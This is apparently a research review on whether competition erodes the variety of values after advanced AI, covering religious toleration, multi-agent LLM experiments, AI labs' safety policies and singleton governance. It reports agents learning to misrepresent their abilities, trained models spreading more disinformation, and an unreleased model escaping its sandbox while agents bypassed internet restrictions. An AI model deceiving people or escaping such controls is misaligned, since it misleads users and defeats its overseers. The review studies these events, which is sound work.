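These cases give some reassurance that a fast-growing group need not take over, but only if its children are free to leave. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* describes a model in which children faithfully copy their parents' preferences, so high fertility always takes over eventually. AI systems that kept their owners' values would fit that model more closely than any church has.

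### Why European rulers began to tolerate other faiths

The Hutterites began in Moravia in 1528, when Catholic and Lutheran rulers were both executing Anabaptists. Today their colonies in Canada and the United States own land and worship freely. Historians have attributed the spread of toleration to stronger states, exhaustion after long wars, and a balance between armed rivals.

The German settlements best fit the idea of a balance. In 1555 the Peace of Augsburg let most German rulers choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for their territories, and let subjects who disagreed emigrate. That settlement broke down in the Thirty Years' War. In 1648 the Peace of Westphalia added Calvinism and largely returned church property and public worship to how they stood in 1624. Freezing each faith's share helped keep the peace among the three faiths until the Holy Roman Empire ended in 1806. But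 the treaties protected faiths that had princes and armies, and left out the Anabaptists, who had neither.

A group that relies on arms for protection can also lose that protection when it loses the arms. In 1598 the Edict of Nantes gave French Protestants freedom of worship in many places, and the king let them garrison fortified towns. The crown took the towns in the 1620s, and in 1685 Louis XIV revoked the edict. More than 150,000 Protestants fled the country.

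In *Persecution and Toleration* (2019), the economists Noel Johnson and Mark Koyama argue that lasting religious freedom required stronger states. Medieval rulers were too weak to govern everyone by the same rules and needed the church's blessing to seem legitimate, so they gave each religious group its own privileges and duties, and withdrew protection when it became inconvenient. Rulers who could collect taxes and run courts themselves depended less on the church and found it easier to apply the same rules to everyone.

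Johnson, Koyama and Robert Warren Anderson had earlier studied 1,366 persecutions of Jews in European cities between 1100 and 1800. Persecution was more likely after unusually cold growing seasons, and the effect was strongest where soil was poor or the state was weak. This is good evidence that weak states failed to protect minorities in hard times, but not that strong states want to protect them. Louis XIV, who had one of the strongest governments in Europe, used it to drive the Protestants out.

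Exhaustion probably helps explain why the fighting stopped, since the Thirty Years' War killed perhaps a fifth or more of the people in the German lands. But exhaustion fades, so it doesn't explain why the peace between faiths outlasted everyone who remembered the war.

A balance of power could therefore bring a truce between large faiths, while small, unarmed ones needed either a strong ruler who would leave them in peace or somewhere else to go. Many Hutterites, for example, moved from the United States to Canada during the First World War to escape anti-German hostility and the persecution of conscientious objectors. A community that owned 1 per cent of the world's wealth after advanced AI would be in a position more like the Hutterites' than the Lutherans'.

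### Limits of the historical evidence

Demographers can study the Amish because the Amish survived. Most minorities that disappeared left few records, so a list of those that lasted makes minorities look safer than they were. Writers illustrating competition have the opposite bias, because they tend to choose farming's displacement of foraging, one of the most complete replacements known.

Values and technology also changed together. Birth rates fell while contraction, city life and women's schooling spread, and toleration grew while rulers were building tax offices and professional courts. Nobody can rerun those centuries with only one of the changes, so how much selection contributed is a matter of judgement. Assadi adds that for most of history people lacked the technology to govern the whole world, so their failure to choose their future is weaker evidence that their descendants will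 fail too.

No past society could copy its workers. The Amish, among the fastest-growing communities in any rich country, take about 20 years to double in number, and each of their children can refuse to join. A community that owned AI workers could double their number as fast as it could pay for computers, and the new workers could not leave without its permission.

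## Experiments with competing AI agents

Researchers can put a population of AI agents through the same competition many times and change one rule at a time, which is impossible with historical events like the spread of farming. These experiments are at most about two years old and use simple games and simulated markets.

### Winning customers, votes and attention

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training a language model to win makes it less honest. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on three tasks: writing sales pitches for products, campaign statements for politicians, and social media posts about news stories. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people, played by another language model, each chose the one they preferred. They then trained the model on the winning versions. In a variant called text feedback, the model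 also learned to predict what the simulated people had thought of each version.

The table shows results for text feedback, which won more votes on average than the simpler method. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its untrained version, minus 50 percentage points. Another model, GPT-4o, judged how often the messages contained each kind of harm.

| Task and harm | Qwen: gain | Qwen: harm before and after | Llama: gain | Llama: harm before and after |
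|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | +0.5 | 0.9% → 1.3% | +5.9 | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | +3.0 | 5.7% → 7.2% | +4.9 | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | +3.0 | 26.7% → 29.9% | +4.9 | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media: disinformation | +7.5 | 1.7% → 4.8% | +2.4 | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe behaviour | +7.5 | 1.6% → 1.9% | +2.4 | 1.0% → 1.4% |

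Harm rose in nine of the ten cases, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. The exception was Llama on social media, which won more votes while spreading less disinformation. The gains also held with real people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons.

Some of the large percentage increases rest on very few messages. Under the simpler training method, Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose by 57 per cent, from about 9 pitches in 1,024 to about 15. Its win rate rose by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so the extra false claims brought almost no benefit. El and Zou repeated the experiment with a simulated audience described by age, income and education instead of by life story. Populism and misrepresentation still rose in every case, but election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour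 fell slightly.

The study is fair evidence that pressure to win can weaken a constraint a developer wanted to keep. It doesn't show that honest models would lose customers over time, because the win rates don't separate votes won by false claims from votes won by livelier writing.

### When cheap answers win

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) changed a population of agents without the retraining used in El and Zou's experiment. Their 20 agents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions an agent receives before each task. In every round, each agent answered the same arithmetic problem and earned 100 units of currency. A wrong answer cost 500 units in one market. The other market had no penalty for wrong answers but charged one unit for each token of output (a word or part of a word).

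Agents started with 1,000 units. When one went bankrupt, an altered copy of one of the five most profitable agents replaced it. Agents received no information about the rules or their own performance.

After 25 rounds, accuracy in the first market had risen from 37 to 94 per cent, averaged over ten runs. In the second it had fallen from 37 to 10 per cent. An agent that used the starting average of 309 tokens lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth, while agents with prompts such as "You are a silent calculator" lasted longer. Accuracy itself had no price, but working through a problem takes tokens, so accuracy fell as agents did less of it. A community's customs could disappear in the same way if they accompany something expensive.

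Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a version in which they replaced two random agents each round, regardless of earnings. Even then, only about 7 of the 20 original lineages survived on average. In the market that charged for tokens, eight of the ten runs ended with every agent descended from a single founder. Small populations therefore lose much of their variety by luck, and without such a control, researchers can easily mistake luck for selection.

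Agents can also adapt without anyone removing the losers. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), pairs of agents with private information about their abilities bid for contracts in 50 scenarios, rewriting their own instructions as they went. Pilgrim and colleagues report that the agents learned to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts by doing so.

### Does cooperation spread?

An early study, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), found that whether agents come to cooperate depends on the model. Twelve agents played a game in which a donor gives up some of its resources and the recipient gets twice that amount. No two agents met more than once, but donors could see how generous the recipient had been to its last partner. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

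Over ten generations, only populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet became clearly more generous on average, and they did so in just three of five runs. Populations of GPT-4o became less generous in all five runs, and those of Gemini 1.5 Flash showed little increase overall. In the three Claude runs where generosity rose, the first generation gave away between 50 and 54 per cent of its resources, compared with 44 and 47 per cent in the other two. Five runs are too few to show that the starting level decided the outcome. New Claude agents were also often more generous than the survivors they learned from, so generosity may have spread because Claude tends to make strategies more generous when it rewrites them, whether or not this benefited the agents.

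Newer models mostly keep a bias towards cooperation when they play in pairs. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a game in which cheating brings a short-term gain. Each population had 12 agents, and the more successful ones were more likely to reproduce, until only one attitude remained. Zúñiga Bolívar ran the simulation 500 times in each setting.

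When the types of agent started in equal numbers, aggression took over in 2 to 27 per cent of runs, depending on the model and prompt, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. Mistakes removed most of this advantage for cooperation. When each move had a 10 per cent chance of flipping by mistake, aggression took over in 14 to 40 per cent of runs. When moves could flip and eight of the 12 agents were aggressive from the start, it took over in 52 to 77 per cent of runs, compared with 67 per cent expected by chance.

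In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found a much worse result in large groups. They simulated 512 users, each with an assistant that was built on Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini and told to act either selfishly or for the group. In each generation, users compared their earnings with those of a random peer and were more likely to copy the peer's model and attitude if the peer had earned more. They ran the simulation 100 times for each game and group size, with 2,000 generations in each run.

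| Game | Acting for the group, groups of 4 | Acting for the group, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying into a common fund | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a shared disaster | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Harvesting a resource that regrows | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

The welfare scale runs from the worst possible total payoff to the best. Group size matters in the common fund game because the game doubles each contribution and divides it equally among the players. A player who contributes one unit gets back half a unit in a group of four and about 0.03 in a group of 64.

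Zúñiga Bolívar notes the tension between the two studies and leaves open whether it comes from population size or the method of copying. Another likely reason is that his agents play the same opponent for 1,000 rounds and can retaliate, while players in the larger study see only how many others cooperated in the previous round. Cooperation did better where agents met repeatedly and remembered who did what, as the theory predicts.

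A model's early success can also be a poor guide to how it will do later. In *CoopEval* (2026), some models that did well in a mixed population lost ground because the proportion of rivals they had done well against changed.

### Conventions and stubborn minorities

Groups of agents can become uniform even when nobody removes the unsuccessful ones. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), 24 agents met in random pairs, and each chose a name from a list of ten letters. A pair gained points if their names matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its last five meetings and did not know that it belonged to a group. Populations of each of the four models tested settled on a single name, and so did populations of 200 agents.

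Ashery and colleagues then started with populations that all used one name and added agents that always used another. The share of these agents needed to convert everyone depended on the model and on which name the majority held, ranging from 2 per cent (about one agent in 48) for Llama 3 to 67 per cent for Llama 2. Llama 3.1 populations that started with the name the model favoured less switched without any of these agents. Earlier experiments with people had found a threshold of about 25 per cent.

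The game rewards agents only for matching, so it is unsurprising that they ended up alike, and switching letters does not mean giving up a way of life. But the experiment does illustrate Bostrom's worry about conversion. A community whose AI agents adapt to whoever they meet could lose its customs to a small neighbour whose agents never adapt, even if both grow equally fast. Below the threshold, the minority kept its own name only because the experimenters had programmed it never to change.

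### Agents with different values

A few recent experiments give agents values closer to those of humans. In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) placed 25 GPT-4o agents in a community with three factories, where they had to earn enough each day to stay alive and could share resources or attack one another. Prompts strengthened or removed one of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values in the agents. Communities without benevolence or concern for security quickly collapsed, while those without tradition boomed briefly.

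These results suggest that some benevolent values help a community survive. But the main measure is the size of the whole community, so it can't show whether benevolent agents outlast selfish ones within it. The community also had no rival.

*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) compares the performance of coding agents given different Schwartz values but the same tasks and rules. Their scores differed, and the difference between agents that valued openness and those that valued conservation was significant. This supports a premise of the erosion argument, that values can affect how well their holders compete. When the agents could revise their own values, the gaps narrowed as the best performers got worse and the worst got better. This looks more like drift towards a common default than a move towards the winning values, which should not have made the best performers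 worse.

None of these studies directly tests whether several value systems can last in competition, and some could not have answered that question. Zúñiga Bolívar's runs end only when one attitude is left, while Willis and colleagues randomly change a few users' attitudes in every generation, so neither attitude can disappear for good. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) comes closer. It starts with equal numbers of three types of agent that pursue different objectives, then uses their payoffs in the replicator equation to calculate which types would spread. This method does not allow agents to change their objectives.

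One result does hint at lasting variety. When groups of four harvested the shared resource in the study by Willis and colleagues, Gemini assistants acting for the group ended with an average of 43 per cent of users over 100 runs, and selfish ones with 41 per cent. The shares in a single run typically differed from these averages by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. The two types of Gemini assistant also behaved fairly similarly, so there was little difference between them for selection to act on. The other two models together kept only 16 per cent of users, so the population remained split between selfish and group-serving assistants but became less varied in its choice of model.

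### What the set-ups build in

The agents in most of these experiments are alike from the start. They often run on a single model, and even rival companies train their models on much of the same text. Prompting one copy to value tradition and another to value pleasure may make them only slightly different. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), agents received value profiles based on the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries what they believe. In nearly half of cases, they failed to show the assigned values within the first two conversations. A researcher who checked only at the end might wrongly conclude that competition had made the agents alike.

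The experimenter also chooses the payoffs. Pilgrim and colleagues produced careful or careless agents from the same starting point by changing what the market charged for. This is good evidence that incentives shape a population, but little evidence of which incentives an economy run by AI would have. Real competitors can also change the rules, for instance by lobbying, forming alliances or moving elsewhere, which the agents in these games mostly can't do.

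These experiments use short runs and small populations, so they can detect only large advantages. If one agent in a population of 12 reproduces 1 per cent faster than the rest, its descendants would take over in 8.8 per cent of runs under the copying process Zúñiga Bolívar uses, compared with 8.3 per cent if it had no advantage. Detecting that difference would take tens of thousands of runs, yet over centuries an advantage that small can make a rare practice dominant. A laboratory population that stays mixed for ten generations is therefore weak evidence against slow erosion of pluralism, and one that collapses in 25 rounds of bankruptcies may have done so mainly because the rules were harsh.

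### A better test

A better experiment would build the four communities with 250 agents each, preferably based on different models and trained to hold their values rather than just prompted. Before the competition, researchers would check that the agents held those values by watching how they spent money when nothing depended on it.

Agents would earn money by doing useful work for one another and for outside customers. They could spend it on what they valued, for no financial return, or on more copies of themselves. Growth rates would depend on the agents' choices, and no one would need to remove the bottom half. Researchers would track each community's share, whether it survived, and whether its members still wanted what they had wanted at the start.

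The same communities should go through several versions of the competition:

- random replacement, to measure what luck and rewriting do on their own;
- free competition, in which agents can't see one another's methods or make deals;
- competition in which they can copy methods and trade;
- competition with a cap on any community's share, which the other communities have to enforce.

After some runs, the researchers would announce that growth no longer brought any advantage. If the music lovers had postponed their concerts to keep up, this would show whether they still wanted them. The reply that slower groups can grow first and spend later depends largely on whether groups still want what they postponed, and nobody has tested this.

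Such a test would need many generations. If one community started with a quarter of the total and grew 5 per cent faster per generation than the other three, it would reach 97 per cent after about 90 generations. At 1 per cent, this would take about 460. Vallinder and Hughes paid $10.21 for a run of 12 Claude agents over ten generations. At that price, 1,000 agents over 100 generations would cost about $8,500 a run, and 20 runs of each of the four versions would cost about $680,000. Willis and colleagues had models write each strategy once as a computer program, which makes thousands of generations affordable. But once a program is fixed, its goals can't change, so an experiment that used this method would miss one of the main ways in which pluralism could erode.

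## Observations of AI companies and deployed AI systems

Unlike the agents in those experiments, which competed under rules that a researcher chose, AI companies compete for real customers. One of them, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published every version of its self-imposed safety rules since 2023. The changes give some idea of what happens to a restraint that one competitor adopts alone. Many millions of people also use these companies' models to help them write, so researchers can check whether their writing is becoming more alike.

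### One company's promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in force from May of that year, described dangerous abilities that a model might gain, such as helping someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon, and the safeguards each would require. If a new model gained one of these abilities before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training until they were.

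Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* replaced these rules in February 2026. It keeps a narrower promise, although press reports such as PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* treated the change as the end of the promise. Anthropic will delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if all its main competitors can show they have contained catastrophic risk and its own protections are worse.

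That leaves out the case that matters most for the erosion argument, in which a careless rival is close behind. In that case, Anthropic may pause but has not promised to. In April it added a line making this freedom explicit, which Anthropic (2026) called a clarification. It has since written that it would "strongly consider" pausing in such cases.

The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused development to improve its safeguards while others continued without them, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Bostrom's argument about a territory that subsidises choirs has the same structure.

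This is evidence that the fear of competition can weaken a restraint, but it is less clear that competition itself weakened this one. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. In the post announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons that would apply even to a company with no competitors. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Some of the safeguards it would eventually need might be beyond any single company, since the research organisation RAND considers it currently impossible to protect a model from the most capable spy agencies. A sceptic could add that the collective action argument is convenient for a company that earns more by continuing, and nobody outside Anthropic can say how much that mattered.

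The old promise also had an exception. In a footnote to the 2025 version, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones, in which case it would have acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to regulate. The change was still substantial, and Williams and Freund call it the policy's most significant update in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The old rules were based on an acceptable level of risk, but the remaining promises to delay depend on what competitors are doing.

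However, Anthropic could drop its safety promise and still care about safety as much as before, just as the music lovers could postpone their concerts and still love music. The episode therefore fits both the claim that competition erodes values and Christiano's reply to it. We could distinguish between them only by seeing what Anthropic did if the pressure ended.

### Restraint that spread

AI companies sometimes copy a competitor's restraint. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted policies broadly similar to its own within months of its first one, and that California, New York and the European Union have begun to require such documents.

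In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), suggests how responsible practices can spread between companies. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is plausible, but the evidence is one executive's experience, and it concerns practices cheap enough to copy. Publishing a safety framework costs a company much less than stopping work for a year. Anthropic itself found the safeguards it introduced in May 2025 affordable, but changed its policy because it expected that later ones would not be.

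In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that a company that stays at the frontier to set a good example also gives its rivals a reason to go faster. If so, Anthropic's example could lead companies to build AI more carefully while leaving everyone less time to be careful.

### Companies that paused anyway

Two leading AI companies stopped work on their best models in 2026, so competition does not always override restraint. In August, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, a closed testing environment (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026). In September, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models altogether after further incidents in which its agents bypassed restrictions on their internet access. OpenAI later wrote that this hurt its competitive position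 and that it had to decide without knowing whether other companies applied comparable standards (InfoCom, *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη*, 2026). At the start of December, it was unclear whether the pause had ended (Webtekno, *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*).

Anthropic followed on 30 November. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company stopped the general release of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next one by about six weeks, from November to January. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model in research on later models.

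OpenAI's pauses are weaker evidence of restraint than they first appear, because pausing may have been the best commercial choice. A company whose agents break into other people's systems risks lawsuits, new regulation and lost customers. The airlines that Boudry and Friederich discuss became safer for similar reasons. Anthropic's delay is harder to explain this way, because Amodei said that no incident had prompted it and described the delays as costly. The company had also just joined the stock market, where investors valued it first at $2 trillion and later at about $1.3 trillion, so its early and unusually public commitment to safety had evidently not ruined it.

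These pauses are also short, and a competing company can absorb a single six-week delay. The 14-day wait, by contrast, recurs with every model. If a company produces a new generation every six months, the wait adds at most about 8 per cent to each cycle, and probably less, since researchers can go on using the older models. If AI speeds up research until a generation takes a month, the same wait could lengthen each cycle by nearly half. A rival that skipped the wait would gain that time with every model. The rule would therefore put Anthropic at the greatest disadvantage in the conditions it is meant for, and nobody has yet seen whether a company would keep it then.

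### Attempts to slow down together

Companies that expect to lose ground by pausing alone have a reason to seek an agreement. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, talked to his staff in early September 2026 about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with employee-level access. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would then seek coordination with authoritarian ones.

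Anthropic committed only to admitting outside evaluators. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) pointed out that this lets outsiders check what Anthropic does without slowing it down, and that everything that would slow it down depends on someone else. Competitors can't simply agree on a pace either, because antitrust law exists to stop rival companies from making such agreements. Amodei thinks some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult and wants the US government to grant an exemption.

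By mid-October, six researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had laptops, office space and access to internal systems at Anthropic. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can't veto their findings, though it can remove narrowly defined kinds of information, and METR may publicly object to the removals. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI, which choose their own outside reviewers, had sought significant control over what those reviewers could publish.

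On the day Amodei published his essay, Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same (Financial Express, *‘We must slow the pace’*, 2026). OpenAI had not yet done so when METR's researchers started at Anthropic.

On 29 September Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House agreeing to independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Two months later, Amodei asked for laws that would go further by making risk assessments and testing compulsory, requiring evaluators inside companies, limiting how far AI can improve itself without people, and controlling the pace of progress at the frontier. He had argued in September that companies should act voluntarily in the meantime because laws take time to pass.

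Within hours, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a proposal of their own. They want companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and to show that their safeguards are adequate before a model passes each limit. InfoCom reports that they argued for common standards partly to keep more careful companies from falling behind, but left open how to enforce the standards.

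OpenAI suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that the figures are hard to compare between companies and miss the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step. OpenAI's own figures come from internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Without a measure they can check, rivals have reason to suspect each other of cheating. Fearon thinks this kind of mistrust can lead rational states to war.

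By the start of December, the companies had agreed to inspection in principle and one had let inspectors in, but none had agreed to a joint speed limit. This is little progress, though two and a half months is a short time to negotiate anything. Agreement should also be easier among these companies than among the four communities, since the companies want broadly similar things.

### How alike AI models are

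Competition could also narrow variety through the products that companies sell. The best-known measurement is *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Liwei Jiang and colleagues. They collected 26,000 real questions that have many good answers, such as requests for a metaphor or a slogan. They then asked each of 25 language models to answer 100 of these questions, repeating each question 50 times.

The answers resembled one another both within and between models. On a scale where 1 means the same meaning, the 50 answers from a single model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Answers from different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When Jiang and colleagues asked for a metaphor about time, most of the 1,250 answers were built around either "time is a river" or "time is a weaver".

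People have also compared time to a river for thousands of years, so a group of humans would repeat itself too. In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett (2025) compared models with people on standard creativity tests, such as thinking of unusual uses for an object, and found that different models' answers resembled one another much more than different people's did.

Jiang and colleagues also collected 31,250 human judgements of answers, with 25 people rating each one. The AI systems that developers use to score answers during training matched human ratings less well where people disagreed. A developer who relies on these scores could unintentionally train a model away from minority tastes.

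### What happens to the people who use them

Similar models don't necessarily make their users similar, so the effect on people needs separate evidence. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) asked about 300 people to write very short stories, some with ideas from OpenAI's GPT-4. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as better, especially those by less creative writers, but these stories were also about 10% more similar to one another than those written without help. Like Alexander's rats, who lost their art through individually sensible choices, the writers each gain by using the AI but together reduce the variety available to readers. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma.

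AI help may also favour some cultures over others. Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha (2025) had 118 people in India and the United States write about topics such as food and festivals, with or without AI suggestions. With the suggestions, the Indian participants' writing moved towards American styles. They could still write in an Indian style, but they had to correct the suggestions more often, so they saved less time than the Americans.

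Some evidence suggests that opinions can shift too. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) gave some of about 1,500 participants a writing assistant set to argue either that social media is good for society or that it is bad. People who wrote with an assistant were more likely to take its side, both in their text and in a survey afterwards. However, the researchers chose the slant and measured opinions only once, shortly after the writing. The experiment shows that a model can shift people's views, but much longer studies of ordinary models would be needed to show that they are making people's views converge.

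Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened in January 2026 and soon had more than a million registered accounts. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) examined the posts and found that the site's average content stabilized quickly, but individual agents stayed different from one another and hardly adapted to the agents they talked to. Unlike the laboratory agents that settled on a single name, agents on Moltbook gain little by agreeing, and many of their differences may come from the people who write their instructions. The site is therefore weak evidence that agents would stay varied if they gained more by agreeing.

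### Whether competition is the cause

Shared training data, rather than competition, could explain the results of nearly all these studies. Companies train their models on much of the same text, and some train on one another's outputs. If a single company released 25 models, their answers might be just as similar.

A study by Vishakh Padmakumar and He He (2024) suggests that shared text is not the whole explanation. They compared essays that people wrote with help from two OpenAI models, GPT-3 and InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 further trained to give answers that people prefer. Essays written with InstructGPT were more alike, but essays written with GPT-3 were not. The similarity came mainly from the model's text, and the sentences that people wrote themselves stayed as varied as before.

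Training a model to please people may therefore narrow what it produces, and companies competing for the same mass market have a strong reason to train models this way. But a monopolist would also want satisfied customers, and competition might reward a company that served unusual tastes well. To test whether competition contributes to the narrowing, a researcher could track rival companies' models over several years and check if those that lost customers became more like those that gained them, as Microsoft's browser did when it adopted Chrome's technology.

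A community's options depend on why the models are alike. If the cause is their training data, the worshippers could train a model on their own books and keep their own way of speaking. If customers reward sameness, the community could still train its own model, but its members might prefer the popular one.

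## Whether enforcing pluralism requires the power it is meant to prevent

OpenAI's proposal for common limits on AI left open how to enforce them. Within a country, the government can make the strongest company obey. Nobody can force the strongest government to obey, and after advanced AI the strongest community might be in that position too. The four communities' 40 per cent cap, for example, works only if someone can take wealth from the savers against their will once they exceed it, and anyone with that power can also take wealth from the music lovers.

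The worry amounts to an argument with three premises:

1. Pluralism lasts only if someone can stop the strongest actor from breaking agreed limits.
2. Anyone who can stop the strongest actor has no rival.
3. Anyone without a rival can impose its own values on everybody else.

If all three are true, pluralism lasts only where someone has the power to end it. The ruler need not use that power, but communities that survive because a ruler tolerates them are in the same position as the French Protestants, who lost their freedom of worship 87 years after an earlier king granted it.

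### Where the argument can fail

Communities may not need anyone to stop the strongest if they can defend themselves, which is one of Assadi's three conditions, or if the strongest has no lasting advantage. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the world's values might stabilise by default if technology stopped changing, people stopped dying of old age, and owners could easily give AI systems any goal without making them less competitive. They call this combination "not very unlikely". Locust-like values are the main threat to it.

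At first, stopping the strongest actor does not seem to require an unrivalled power. In year 10, the three spending communities together own 71 per cent of all wealth, so they could restrain the savers even though each is poorer than the savers. By the time the savers reach the cap, the other three own 20 per cent each. The savers would then be as rich as the other two combined if they persuaded one community to stay neutral, and would win if they persuaded it to join them.

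Bostrom imagines a war over resources in which agents can prove, perhaps by letting others scan their minds, that they have joined one side permanently. Rival coalitions would bargain for members, and some eudaemonic agents would get good terms from the side that later won. Since the winners could never change sides, those terms would hold forever. Bostrom points out that such an alliance would be a singleton, because it could keep the peace and enforce basic laws among its members. It would also have to stop slow internal changes from overturning its agreement. He thinks people could reach the same result with fewer losses by creating a singleton without the war.

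But Bostrom's idea of a singleton is broad. An alliance that acts only when all its members agree could count as one, and it could not easily impose one set of values, because its members may agree on little beyond keeping the peace. So the argument depends on what "no rival" means. If any stable arrangement that keeps the peace qualifies, then restraining the strongest actor forever does require such an arrangement, but it may have no values of its own to impose. If only a single ruler with an army qualifies, that ruler could impose its values, but it is not obvious that restraint requires such a ruler.

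### What Bostrom would have a singleton do

Bostrom's note on singletons lists problems that rival powers create for one another. They include a race to colonize space, evolution in directions nobody wants, and arms races, which are expensive even without war. One state might also develop a decisive technology first and take everything, whereas a singleton created beforehand might have shared the benefits more fairly.

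Bostrom concedes that a bad singleton would be dangerous because no outside power could correct it, and that some singletons would need costly extra layers of bureaucracy. He also concedes that trying to create one by force among well-armed rivals could be dangerous, though trying to prevent one could be too. With good enough surveillance and mind control, a singleton might never fall. Bostrom suggests that a good one might deliberately keep many different societies within it to protect against stagnation. That variety would help it notice honest mistakes, but would last only as long as the singleton wanted it.

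Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form, partly because people have organised themselves in ever larger units, from bands to chiefdoms, nation states and international bodies. This trend is some evidence for his view, but outside rivals gave many of those units a reason to hold together. A singleton would have no outside rivals, so it might be harder to keep together than to form.

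The policies Nick Bostrom proposed in 2004 are fairly mild. He prefers taxing the outsourcing of mental work, and subsidising minds that do their own thinking, to banning outsourcing. A ban would be crude because outsourcing is often the most efficient option, and a tax would let it continue where it is most useful. He would ban only the most dangerous kinds of agent, because preventing every unwelcome variant might require a completely static society. He would leave most non-eudaemonic agents alone and act only against those that reduce the total resources available to eudaemonic ones.

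In the four-community case, a singleton could take a third of the savers' income and split it equally among the other three. Each spending community would then have a ninth more income than it earned. If the spending communities still spent two-fifths of their income, all four communities would grow at 3.3 per cent a year, and each would keep a quarter of all wealth.

Subsidies like these require the singleton to judge which ways of life deserve them. If it supports worship, it has to decide whether a new sect counts as a religion, and its own values can influence that decision even if it means well. A cap on wealth doesn't require this judgement, though it protects cruel communities as much as kind ones.

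Enforcing pluralism across space is more intrusive. Bostrom suggests that a singleton could keep control of distant settlers by giving them a basic desire to obey its laws and to pass that desire on. This would mean choosing some of the settlers' values for them.

### Constitutions that AI enforces

Past rulers relied on people to carry out their laws, and people die, take bribes and change their minds. The philosopher William MacAskill, writing for Forethought, describes how a dominant power could enforce a constitution without them:

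1. Train an AGI to understand the text and to want to uphold it.
2. Give the AGI the means to do so. It could run the country, or every military and police system could obey the constitution and consult the AGI in disputes. These systems would also watch for anyone trying to build soldiers or police loyal to someone else.
3. Store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single accident or attack can destroy them all.
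4. Restart the original regularly to check on its successors. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means.

A constitution would not cover every case. For a new case, Finnveden and colleagues suggest starting several fresh copies of the original AI, explaining the situation to each differently, and letting them discuss it. If some questions made the AI systems doubt the founding principles, a very cautious institution could keep them from considering those questions. In extreme cases, it might halt philosophy or all technological progress, so a constitution written to protect variety could end up suppressing it.

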